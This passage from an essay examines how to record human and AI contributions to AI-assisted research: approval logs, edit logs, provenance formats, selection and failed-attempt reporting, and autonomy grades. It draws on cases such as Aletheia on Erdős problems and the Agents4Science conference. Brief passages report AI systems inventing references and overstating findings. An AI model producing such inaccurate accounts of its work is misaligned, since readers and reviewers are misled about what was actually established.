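In one of their examples, whether a claim is true depends on a small human decision. They ran automatic mathematical checks on the claim that the largest value of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup>, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.368, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Only the author can say which was meant, and a dialog report would record that choice as a human contribution.

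However, Eigner and colleagues did not produce a dialog report for this example, and they offer no test of whether two people or AI systems would write similar reports from the same conversation. Agreement could well be low for inflection points, because the agent has to judge how the next answer would have differed without a given turn, and it doesn't rerun anything to check. The method also misses whatever people did outside the conversation.

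### Recorded approvals in Paper Pilot

A dialog report reconstructs human decisions afterwards, whereas *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) fixes the decision points in advance. It is a set of procedures for writing a scientific manuscript with an AI model. The person responsible, called the manuscript owner, must pass eight approval gates: scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, disagreements with AI reviewers, each section, and final release. Each gate has conditions that block progress, such as a number that nobody can trace to a source.

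For every claim in the manuscript, the record includes the exact wording, the evidence, the approval status, the approver's role, the time and the revision history. This is much better than a general statement that the authors reviewed the text, because a reader can look up who accepted a particular claim and on what basis.

Jha and colleagues wrote their own paper with Paper Pilot and published a summary of the process. Some of the owner's inputs clearly shaped the work, such as naming the target journal, which led to a revision of the title, abstract and keywords. Others are nearly empty, such as the one for the related work section, where the recorded input is "Continue command" and the outcome is "Drafted". The full gate records are in a separate repository, but a bare "continue" can't show whether the owner read the section closely or at all.

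In their main test, Jha and colleagues also found that strict drafting rules stopped AI models from inventing citations. That test compared two sets of instructions, with no person approving anything, so it is evidence for the rules but little evidence for the value of the human approvals. Recorded approvals establish who took responsibility for a claim, but showing that the person checked it would require something else, such as a note of what they looked at or a list of the claims they rejected.

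### Edit logs

An edit log starts from a copy of the machine's output saved before anyone edits it. Ordinary version-control software can then list every later change. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) recommends keeping these "human editing traces", along with prompts and outputs, to separate what the AI produced from what the authors finally decided.

Summarising an edit log by size, for example by reporting that people changed 0.1% of the words, can be very misleading. If the system wrote "filtering did improve accuracy", inserting "not" reverses the paper's conclusion. Reformatting sixty references changes far more text but none of the claims. Formal mathematics is just as sensitive to small changes. Eigner and colleagues cite a case in which "odd" became "prime" in a translation for a proof checker, and the software still accepted the statement as well formed.

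An edit log should therefore label each change by what it does. Reasonable labels would be formatting, language, correction of a fact or citation, and change to a claim or its certainty. Paper Pilot similarly requires a revision that adds a number, comparison or interpretation to go through the evidence checks again, and it fails a revision that turns an assumption into a fact.

Even a careful edit log misses indirect edits. If a researcher tells the system to tone down its conclusion, the system rewrites the text itself, and a comparison of its final output with the published version shows no human change. Similarly, Kosmos's final report drew on titles and summaries that people had rewritten. Instructions to revise text belong in the intervention log, with copies of the text from before and after the revision.

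Some teams avoid the problem by publishing the machine's text unedited. Fei and colleagues did this with the MatHarness manuscript, which mentions a "companion study" that is actually an earlier draft by the same system. They left the phrase in and explained it in their own paper. The manuscript is slightly confusing as a result, but readers know that the system wrote it.

### Machine-readable records

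People can read a log in an appendix, but software needs a shared format to search or combine many logs. The usual starting point is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing provenance (where data came from and how it was produced). PROV has three core classes: entities (such as files), activities (such as a calculation) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the arithmetic project, the restart would be an activity. The record would link it to the engineer (the agent), the saved job (the entity it used) and the finished results (the entity it produced).

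RO-Crate is a format for bundling research files with their descriptions, and one extension covers runs of computational workflows. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents by recording each prompt, the model and its settings, the response, and the tool that used it. The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer and one bad decision can affect the next. An engineer can use the full record to trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and data behind it. The paper also mentions PROV-DfA, another PROV extension, which covers human actions in workflows that people steer.

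These formats can store an intervention log, but they don't specify what it should contain. *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) points out that formats for AI agents are built around calls to a model or actions by the agent, and leave out the user's assessment. *LLMography* (2026) adds that general provenance models don't specify how to represent corrections, rejected alternatives or human validation. Two teams could use PROV and still mean different things by "approval". Vetoes are particularly easy to miss because provenance software often works backwards from a result to its sources, and a rejected plan has no result.

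Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes, is an early precedent for a more complete record. Its developers built a formal vocabulary for its experiments, LABORS, and another for experimental actions by both humans and machines, EXACT. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, the resulting record connected the experimental information to the observations in a tree ten levels deep, with more than 10,000 research elements. The developers published the record in a logic programming language, which let other software query it.

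*Representation of research hypotheses* reports that the robot scientist Adam could start about 1,000 experiments and make over 200,000 observations a day. Nobody could have recorded all of this by hand. Adam's developers were still selective about what to log. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* explains that a robot scientist could log every movement of its arms, but that it is better to keep only essential information in a structured form. The metadata for Adam's experiments included the time and the investigator.

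Adam's developers had an easier task than developers of current systems because they knew in advance what kinds of experiment it would run. A researcher can type anything into a language model, and somebody then has to classify the message as a suggestion, a veto or small talk. But EXACT shows that one record can include both human and machine actions.

### The objections of cost and privacy

Researchers may reasonably object that logging takes time. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant with a built-in notebook, notes that universities have been slow to adopt electronic lab notebooks, and that adoption depends partly on not adding undue work. It addresses this by requiring the AI to write an entry as a condition of taking each step. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) similarly proposes software that records decisions and dead ends as a side effect of normal work.

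Software can automatically log what people type into the system, but it can't record a conversation over lunch or the reason for a choice. People have to write those entries themselves, which probably wouldn't take long. In the MatHarness project, the system made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times. At five minutes an entry, writing down the reasons would have taken 80 minutes over several weeks. It would take longer for a researcher who exchanges hundreds of messages a day with a system. That researcher could write reasons only for messages that change the plan, a claim or the choice of results, and let software count the rest.

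Human input can also go unreported when it is logged separately. K-Dense BYOK stores the researcher's comments in their own file so that they can't alter the AI's notebook, but a team that published only the notebook would leave out the comments.

Privacy is the more serious objection. A full log may contain unpublished ideas, confidential data and blunt remarks about colleagues. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) advises astronomers to be careful about giving AI tools unpublished results or messages from collaborators. Publishing a log word for word could expose the same material to everyone. Ntampaka and colleagues also argue that disclosure should not become surveillance and works only if people can disclose safely. A junior researcher whose mistaken suggestions are all made public has good reason to discuss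 ideas elsewhere, which would make the log less complete.

Teams can reduce these problems by giving roles instead of names and summaries instead of quotations. They can also withhold an entry's content without deleting the entry. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) mentions a proposal to preserve an event's identity when access to its content is restricted. Readers would still see that the lead researcher made a scientific suggestion on Tuesday at 10:20 and that the reported accuracy then fell by 13 points. They would have to trust the label "scientific suggestion" unless a journal editor or auditor could read the original message in confidence and the log was stored in a way that reveals tampering.

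## How should failed attempts and selection be reported?

An intervention log can record that somebody chose a result, but how much the choice mattered depends on the results they rejected. Suppose a team runs a system 64 times on the same open problem, reads all 64 proofs, and publishes the only correct one unchanged. Many of the 63 wrong proofs probably looked convincing, and somebody with enough expertise had to identify the correct one. Anyone who wants to repeat the success needs both the system and someone with that expertise.

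### What choosing can add

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.02, this chance passes one half at 35 attempts and reaches about 87% at 100. A team could therefore truthfully report a success from a system that fails 98% of the time.

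Real attempts often break the assumption that each has an equal chance of success. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI models on 68 open conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They made repeated attempts with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under varying budgets. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. All 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed.

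In total, 14 of these 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had that same chance, about three attempts per conjecture should have solved roughly a dozen of the 61. GPT-6 Astra solved five, because its successes clustered on a few conjectures. Extra attempts at one problem therefore tend to help less than the formula implies with an average success rate.

The formula also gives only the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a hundred attempts include one correct proof, the team still has to recognise it to benefit from it.

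Another formula gives the most content a chooser can supply by picking. Someone who picks one of *n* outputs supplies at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 64 outputs the limit is 6 bits, since six halvings narrow 64 down to one. This assumes that the list is complete before anyone chooses and that the chooser only picks. A chooser who also sent comments and asked for another batch would supply more. The choice reaches the limit only if all the outputs were equally likely to be picked. If 60 of the 64 outputs are proofs that obviously break off halfway, choosing among the other four supplies at most 2 bits.

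The AI Scientist-v2's pest detection paper came from choices among 136 ideas, 16 experiments and 6 write-ups, which allowed 13,056 combinations. Specifying one combination takes just under 14 bits of information, about as much as picking one word from a 13,000-word dictionary. This supports the team's view that choosing a paper is very different from writing it.

But the number of bits is a poor guide to how much the choice is worth. Identifying the one correct proof among 64 takes only six bits of selection, but a specialist might need weeks to find it. Selection can turn a 2% success rate into an 87% chance of having something to publish while adding almost nothing to the text. The limit also grows when people choose repeatedly. Picking one of 64 continuations at each of 50 steps allows up to 300 bits, enough to greatly influence a project's direction.

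### A worked example: 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind published unusually complete figures for one large attempt. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a system called Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 problems then marked open on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, Erdős Problems. The success rates are well out of date, and DeepMind had a much stronger model within two months, but the way the team accounted for its failures is still useful.

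| Stage | Number | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | The website's "open" label |
| Candidate answers | 212 | Aletheia's own verifier |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | Human graders, who marked 12 as ambiguous |
| Technically correct | 63 | Human graders |
| Correct as intended | 13 | Specialists |
| Credited as autonomous and new | 4 | Specialists, after searching the literature |

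Aletheia drafts a solution, then checks it with a separate verifier and revises it until the verifier approves it or the system reaches a preset limit. The verifier is a language model working in ordinary mathematical prose, so it can be wrong. It approved 137 answers that people later found to be fundamentally flawed.

A team of mathematicians then reviewed the 212 candidates. Most weren't experts in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly, accepting that some of their judgments would be unreliable. They passed 27 candidates to a smaller group of specialists, who also consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The 27 are hard to place among the stages in the table because 63 answers were technically correct. Presumably the graders had already set aside many valid answers to misread questions.

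All 50 such answers proved something other than what Erdős had meant to ask, and the proofs were often trivial. Some problem statements contained errors, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often the wording was ambiguous, and the team hadn't given Aletheia the website's definitions.

Only some of the 13 remaining answers were new. For five problems, Aletheia had found a published solution that the website had missed. For others, it had produced its own proof, but people then found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues say that checking the literature and the intended meaning took longer than any other step. Their count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five before they published in January. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) later reduced it to four by reclassifying one as a rediscovery. Two of the four answer only part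 of a problem, and the team's experts thought none would merit a paper by itself.

The success rate depends heavily on which of these numbers go into it.

| Calculation | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 63 / 200 | 31.5% | Gradable answers that were valid proofs of something |
| 13 / 200 | 6.5% | Gradable answers that dealt with the intended problem |
| 13 / 700 | 1.9% | Problems tried that led to such an answer |
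| 4 / 700 | 0.6% | Problems tried that led to something new |

The 6.5% figure would help a mathematician decide whether to read Aletheia's next answer, and the 0.6% figure would help someone who wants to know how many open problems it would settle. An announcement of "13 open problems addressed" would include neither figure.

In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI for formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) caution against treating even 13/700 as a rate of successful proof. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia only located, and the 700 include problems that were never really open. The human graders also saw only answers that the verifier had approved, so they would have missed any correct proof it wrongly rejected.

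Feng and colleagues emphasised these totals on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They argue that people who say AI is accelerating science usually present only the cases where it saved time, and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors, and searching for earlier work that the AI may have reproduced without credit.

### Who chose, and from what

Readers need to know whether a person or a program made the selection, and whether it was a selection of outputs or of problems.

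| | A person chooses | A program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Among outputs | Reading several proofs and keeping the best | Keeping whatever passes a proof checker |
| Among problems | Announcing the most striking results | Asking a language model for promising conjectures |

**Outputs.** Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported their selection very differently on the same ten problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians release research problems they have solved but not yet published. Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia twice in February 2026, with a different underlying model each time. They pasted in the problems unchanged and filtered the answers with a prompt fixed beforehand. By the majority view of the experts they consulted, one run solved four problems and the other solved five. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six.

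The figure of six is fair if readers know that it counts the better of two answers to each problem. But choosing the better answer required experts. On Problem 7, for example, one run produced a correct proof and the other a critically flawed one. A user without an expert would have had both proofs and might not have known which was correct.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) includes attempts at all ten problems and describes five as having a high chance of being correct. For some problems, OpenAI presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Staff also sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. But "a few" could mean three or ten, so readers can't work out how well a single attempt did.

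When an automatic checker separates successful attempts from failed ones, anyone who runs the system gets the same filter. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. If such a system makes a hundred attempts and Lean accepts one, nobody has to read the other 99. It therefore seems reasonable to credit the success to the system, as long as the developers report the cost of all hundred attempts.

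People still have to decide whether the statement in Lean matches the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the nine Erdős results and found that they concerned seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. In other cases the agent had proved a variant or only some of the parts, or the answer depended on how to interpret "density". Checking programs can also disagree. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested ordinary language models on the same 492 conjectures. One checker accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions, and a second accepted 144.

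When people adjust a checker after seeing the results, as The AI Scientist-v2's team did with its automated reviewer, the checker is partly a human filter too. Researchers should therefore report whether anyone changed the checker during the project and how often it is wrong.

The choice of problems can affect a success rate far more than the choice of outputs. Tsoukalas and colleagues asked Google's Gemini model to pick, from a pool of 2,649 conjectures, 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. They later dropped eight for technical reasons, leaving the 492. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random hundred of these, with up to $200 per conjecture. The same model solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, which Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest, with up to $300 each. Both figures have a clear denominator, but they are of little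 use to a reader who doesn't know how the problems were chosen.

Choosing which problems to report after the runs inflates the success rate, while choosing them beforehand only limits what the rate applies to. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. These are major results however many problems were attempted. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but that there was "no news" of how many problems it had spent as much on without a solution. If the model had solved one in ten at $2,000 an attempt, each solution would have cost $20,000.

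This kind of selection can occur even when nobody intervenes in a run. Aletheia produced, without human intervention, all the mathematical content of a paper on "eigenweights", which are constants in arithmetic geometry. Feng and colleagues explain that the paper came from a wider test on research problems, and that Aletheia made no autonomous progress on most of them. They propose "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and AI worked on a result, but a card for this paper alone would leave out the problems on which Aletheia failed.

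### What a selection report should contain

A selection ratio such as "one in 64" is a good start, but readers need six items to interpret it. FrontierMath Erdős supplies nearly all of them.

| Item | What to state | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | The full list, and how people chose it | 68 conjectures, picked by Bloom from 652 open problems |
| Runs per problem | The number, including crashes and restarts | One, with later attempts reported separately |
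| Stopping rule | What ends a run, and what ends the series | An accepted proof, $300 or 72 hours |
| Filter | Who or what sorted the outputs | A program that checks Lean proofs |
| Selection rule | The rule, and when the team fixed it | Every accepted proof within the budget counts, as fixed beforehand |
| Discarded outputs | How many, why they failed, and where to read them | 66 attempts that reached $300 without a proof |

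Stopping at the first success can inflate reported success rates, and this bias is easy to overlook. Suppose several teams each run a system with a 2% success rate until it first succeeds, then report one success in however many runs they needed. Some will succeed early by luck and report one in three or one in ten. The average of their reported rates would be about 8%, four times the true rate. A team avoids this bias if it fixes the number of runs in advance and reports the result even when every run fails.

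Whether the team set the selection rule before or after seeing the results also matters. Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had published the model's prices, and their software underestimated its costs by almost half, so the model had a larger budget than intended. It disproved a conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem", at a true cost of $405. Since the limit was $300, they left this result out of the score and reported two successes instead of three. If they had chosen the limit after seeing the results, $500 would have looked just as reasonable.

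They reported the disproof separately, along with all their less systematic attempts. With several attempts per conjecture and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the average cost per solved conjecture, including failures, was about $44,000.

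Other papers treat the cost of failed attempts differently. *h1* (2026), which describes another theorem-proving system, reports the cost of successful attempts only. For one Erdős problem all 16 attempts timed out, so this cost is undefined, though the success rates count all 16 as failures. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a service that writes Lean proofs for researchers, includes every failed attempt in its cost per problem and offers access to all recorded runs on request. This seems the best practice, because users pay for failed attempts too.

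Reports need to state how they count crashed runs because developers disagree about whether these are failures. *h1* counts errors as failures, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom left out additional attempts that infrastructure faults had cut short. Either choice is defensible. Leaving out crashes makes sense if they are unrelated to the problem's difficulty, but long, difficult runs may well crash more often.

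Common software makes it easy to lose track of failed runs. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. In 31 of the 51 entries they scored, the code dropped failures without a visible count. They also re-graded saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the reporting rule could move a score by 20.9 percentage points.

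Masters and colleagues propose that developers publish each run's record with a "drops manifest" that lists what the reported score used and left out. This manifest could supply most of a selection report's section on discarded outputs, and it would be much more informative than the bare "yes" in Ding and colleagues' audit.

A selection report doesn't have to be long. The hypothetical team with 64 proofs could write:

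> We tried five problems from our own field, with 64 runs on each, a number we set beforehand. Two of us read every proof, and we published any that we both judged correct. We found one, and the other 319 are in the repository, sorted by type of error.

Reporting the other four problems changes the ratio from one in 64 to one in 320 and shows that the system failed on four of the five.

### Exploratory work and the missing denominator

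Many researchers would object that their work doesn't divide into attempts. A mathematician might put a question to a system, rephrase it twice, give up, and come back two months later with a newer model and a partial idea. It isn't clear whether that is one attempt or four. OpenAI's First Proof entry involved a model still in training, so attempts a few days apart used different versions. Feng and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI's part in several of their papers with another system, and found that in one case the original interaction had been too messy to replicate exactly.

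A success rate can mislead even when its denominator is clearly reported. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much work people have already put into them. A company could raise its success rate just by adding easy problems to the list.

These objections are good reasons not to demand a single precise success rate from exploratory work, but weaker reasons for reporting nothing. If a team can say only that it made between 30 and 100 attempts for one success, readers still learn that the rate is roughly 1% to 3%. They can then rule out a system that succeeds half the time, which they couldn't do from the success alone.

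A register of attempts would be better still. Each entry would give the date, the problem, the version of the system and, later, the outcome. The team should make the entry when an attempt starts, because people easily forget the ones they abandon. Software could do this automatically when a run starts. Nobody has to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, since readers can group the entries as they like. The mathematician with the rephrased question would have four entries under one problem, which readers could count as one attempt or four.

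Adamczewski and Bloom's additional attempts show that this is workable. They varied the budgets and the setup, tried some conjectures more often than others, and lost some runs to technical faults. They warn readers not to treat the result as a benchmark score, but still report how many attempts they made at each solved conjecture and how many attempts failed on the rest. Tao's public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems is a looser register that relies on people to report what they tried. Preregistering the list of problems would make it harder to leave out failures.

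One team's register can't correct for selection across teams. If 50 groups each attempt a problem twice and only one attempt succeeds, the successful group can accurately report one success in two attempts, even though the groups made 100 attempts in total. The other 49 groups have little reason to publish. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture, describes the available evidence as subject to "severe reporting bias", with the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost often undisclosed. He calls for new venues for negative and partial results, where those 49 groups could report their failures.

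## What do the proposed autonomy statements ask authors to declare?

Authors use an autonomy statement to declare who did what in their paper. Readers of a single paper mostly want this information, whereas a register of attempts shows how often an AI research system succeeds. Autonomy statements are self-reports, and authors have tried writing them as letter grades, short tables of who did what in which order, percentages for each stage of the research, and ordinary paragraphs.

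### Google DeepMind's letter grades

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues propose grading AI-assisted mathematics on two scales, one for autonomy and one for mathematical significance. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They also consulted eleven mathematicians outside the author team, and a dominant theme in their responses was a wish for openness about the AI's role and the result's importance.

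| Autonomy grade | Definition | Examples from the team's own work |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produce the core mathematics, and any AI contribution is minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof the authors could have written | Papers on "arithmetic volumes" and on decision-making algorithms |
| C, collaboration | People and AI both contribute in an essential way | Papers on independent sets and on a generalised Erdős problem |
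| A, essentially autonomous | AI produces the core mathematics without any essential human intervention | The eigenweights paper and the solutions to Erdős problems |

The significance scale runs from 0 to 4. A Level 0 result is about as new as an Olympiad problem or an exercise for doctoral students. Level 1 is a new result that falls short of a research paper. Level 2 covers anything publishable in a reputable research journal. Level 3 is a major advance of the kind published in the top five general mathematics journals. Level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

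Having two scales helps to prevent the common mistake of assuming that any open problem AI solves autonomously is a major advance. Feng and colleagues, for example, grade one of their four new Erdős solutions A1 and the other three A0. They left out another solution because the problem, which Erdős posed in 1980, was nearly identical to one on a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

Level 2 is much less informative. Feng and colleagues deliberately made it broad enough to cover the vast majority of professional papers, from the very minor to the extremely influential, because they saw no other way to avoid disputes about human research. They warn the public not to read A2 as evidence that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. They also say that only experts in the field can judge significance, so an outsider can't assign this half of the grade.

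In March 2026, they knew of no autonomous result close to Level 3. The upper levels have since become relevant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded this central conjecture about the limits of efficient computation as a warm-up for the more famous P ≠ NP.

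The definition of H depends partly on whether the authors could have done the AI's part themselves. This is easy to establish for the paper on arithmetic volumes. Its authors already had a proof of one calculation, but they replaced it with a DeepMind model's proof, which they liked better.

The paper on decision-making algorithms is harder to grade. The mathematician Carlo Pagano had proved a bound good enough for the algorithm, and several colleagues reached the same bound with variants of his argument. Aletheia then found an argument that gave a significantly better bound than any person or other AI system had found. Feng and colleagues still grade the paper H, on the grounds that the AI's contributions were a small part of the paper and that the authors could have supplied them. The first reason seems fair, since the paper's main conclusion needed only the weaker bound, but the second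 is doubtful because several people had worked on the problem without finding as good a bound.

A paper also gets an H if talking to an AI led the authors to a key idea or reference, but the AI made no mathematical contribution. Feng and colleagues would give it an H even if the research might never have happened without the AI. So the letter shows who produced the mathematics, but not how much the AI sped up or enabled the work.

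### The interaction card for the eigenweights paper

For more detail, Feng and colleagues propose the human-AI interaction card, named after the "model cards" that describe AI models. It lists the main exchanges in order, records whether a person or an AI system was responsible for each, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. They published cards for three papers, one graded A and two graded C.

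The grade A paper is the one on eigenweights. The three queries on its card concern three families of groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The families are called types A, C and D, and these letters are unrelated to the grades.

| Step | Who | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Asked for the eigenweights for groups of type A |
| 2 | Aletheia | A fully correct solution, with the main techniques named |
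| 3 | Human | Asked for the eigenweights for groups of type C |
| 4 | Aletheia | A fully correct solution that adapted the same techniques |
| 5 | Human | Asked for the eigenweights for groups of type D |
| 6 | Aletheia | A fully correct solution that adapted them again |

The card records the exchange clearly. Nobody corrected Aletheia or suggested a method, and it used techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field that the people who raised the question did not know well. The card therefore supports the claim that AI produced the mathematics.

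However, the card leaves out what happened before Aletheia was given the problem. The question came from an earlier project in which Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had worked out some eigenweights but had no general formula. They knew the answer for one family, and that calculation went into an internal test for DeepMind's models. No model could solve it at first. Then the model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad got it right, which encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem. By then, people had posed a precise question and had some evidence that a model could answer it.

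The card also doesn't cover the writing of the paper. In their introduction, Feng and colleagues describe the paper as "generated by AI without any human intervention", but a few pages later they explain that people wrote the final versions of all their papers, starting from Aletheia's outputs. They did so because authors are accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and they think only people can bear that responsibility.

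This is almost the reverse of The AI Scientist-v2's workshop papers, where the system wrote every word but people chose which papers to submit. "Generated by AI" is accurate for the text of those papers and for the mathematics of the eigenweights paper. A reader who saw only that phrase could easily assume it covered both in each case.

The format has room for the missing steps. The card for the paper on independent sets, which are collections of points in a network with no two directly connected, ends with human work. In that project:

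- people asked for an inequality, and Google's Gemini Deep Think model proved it
- people asked for a harder version, and Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas
- people worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs

The eigenweights card could have had a similar last row for writing the paper and a first row for the work that led to the question.

Even the longer card omits some details. Feng and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also gave the harder question to other models, and that only Aletheia's answer was useful. People had therefore compared answers from several systems and picked one, but the card shows a single query and a single response. The card also lists Gemini 3 Deep Think as the model that proved the first inequality, while the main text lists Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and anyone repeating the work would need to know which is correct.

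The third card covers the generalised Erdős problem, where people and AI took turns extending a solution and people finally proved the strongest version. The card has only five rows, although Feng and colleagues later found the interaction too messy to replicate exactly. A short card can make a long, untidy exchange look simpler than it was, which is a good reason to publish the transcript too.

Feng and colleagues say their interactions were clean enough to fit on a card, but that other projects may not fit the same template and authors should have discretion over the presentation. For results graded C or A, they suggest that authors publish at least the most important raw prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential new insights. They call the framework a starting point and say any universal standard must come from mathematicians themselves.

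Their suggested minimum would help readers confirm what the AI contributed. It would be less useful for identifying what people contributed, because a human hint might be in a message that nobody thought important enough to publish. It also doesn't apply to papers graded H, so a reader who suspected that a paper graded H should be graded C might have nothing to check.

### Percentages for each stage at Agents4Science

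Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 for research done mainly by AI. Under its published rules, the AI had to act as sole first author and do the coding, figures and writing. People could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, and the organisers asked them to document what they did.

Every submission had to include a checklist about AI involvement. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), explain that authors chose one of four grades:

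- **A:** people contributed at least 95%
- **B:** people contributed 50–95%
- **C:** AI contributed 50–95%
- **D:** AI contributed at least 95%

Agents4Science orders its letter grades in the opposite direction to DeepMind. An A means almost entirely human work at Agents4Science and essentially autonomous AI work in the Aletheia paper, so a quoted grade is ambiguous unless its scale is named.

Authors gave separate grades for developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the manuscript. The conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions.

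| Grades reported | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| D at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| A or B for at least one stage | 43.3% | 44.7% |

D at every stage was the most common pattern among submissions. It was rarer among accepted papers, which leads Bianchi and colleagues to suggest that higher-quality work tended to involve people more. This evidence is weak. If the grades had nothing to do with acceptance, about 11 accepted papers would have had D at every stage, instead of 7. A difference of four papers could easily be chance, and the share with C or D at every stage was almost the same among accepted papers as among submissions. The percentages for these two patterns among accepted papers correspond to 7 and 26 out of 47, so one of the 48 accepted papers seems to be missing from the figures.

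Acceptance was also an imperfect measure of quality. Three language models reviewed every paper, and a human expert saw only the 79 highest-scoring papers. One model gave far higher scores than the human experts did. Its review described one submission as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the submission's authors had reported only the positive results.

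The conference was only for AI-led research, so authors had an incentive to exaggerate the AI's part, and they could have done so by entering D for all four stages. More than two fifths of the submissions reported at least one stage in which people did most of the work, which is mildly reassuring.

Grading each stage separately is the best feature of this checklist. People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. One letter for the whole paper would have hidden this difference. It would also have given the same grade to a paper in which AI tested a person's idea and one in which a person tested an AI's idea, if the overall human and AI shares were about equal.

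The percentages are more of a problem, because Bianchi and colleagues don't explain in their report what they are percentages of. Suppose a researcher writes a one-sentence hypothesis, and the AI runs 200 literature searches and rewrites the sentence slightly. Authors could honestly report that the AI contributed over 95% if they measure hours or words, or almost nothing if they measure ideas.

One of the conference's three top papers had a similar difficulty. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025) reports that Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork, described the kinds of problems her company deals with to ChatGPT and asked for paper ideas. One became the prize-winning study, which simulated a job market. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the paper reported C or D at every stage, which is reasonable if the idea belongs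 to whoever first put it into words. But Terragni's description also shaped the idea, and somebody presumably picked it from the list. Authors can include the description and the choice in a percentage only by guessing how much each contributed.

A percentage also doesn't show whether anyone checked the AI's work. The organisers used an automatic tool to look for made-up references, and it flagged 142 of the 253 submissions as having at least one. Readers can't tell from a D for writing whether a person had checked the references.

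A quick check can matter a great deal. Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with AI on a study of what happened when San Francisco waived high towing fees. She told Science News that the AI kept giving the wrong date for when the new rule began, and that she found the mistake by checking the original source. The wrong date could have undermined any comparison of the periods before and after the rule. Fong described the core scientific work as "human-driven", even though she was presenting at a conference where AI was supposed to be the main contributor.

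Authors disclosed some of this human work in another part of the checklist, where they could describe the AI's limitations. They wrote about invented references, overstated findings, faulty code, and errors that people had to correct. Readers can learn more about what people did from these comments than from the grades. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist. It would help if those journals kept the comment box and asked authors to describe in it what people corrected.

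### Statements in the authors' own words

Authors without a template usually write a short paragraph. These paragraphs can differ a lot even within one field, as they do in two November 2026 papers on algorithms.

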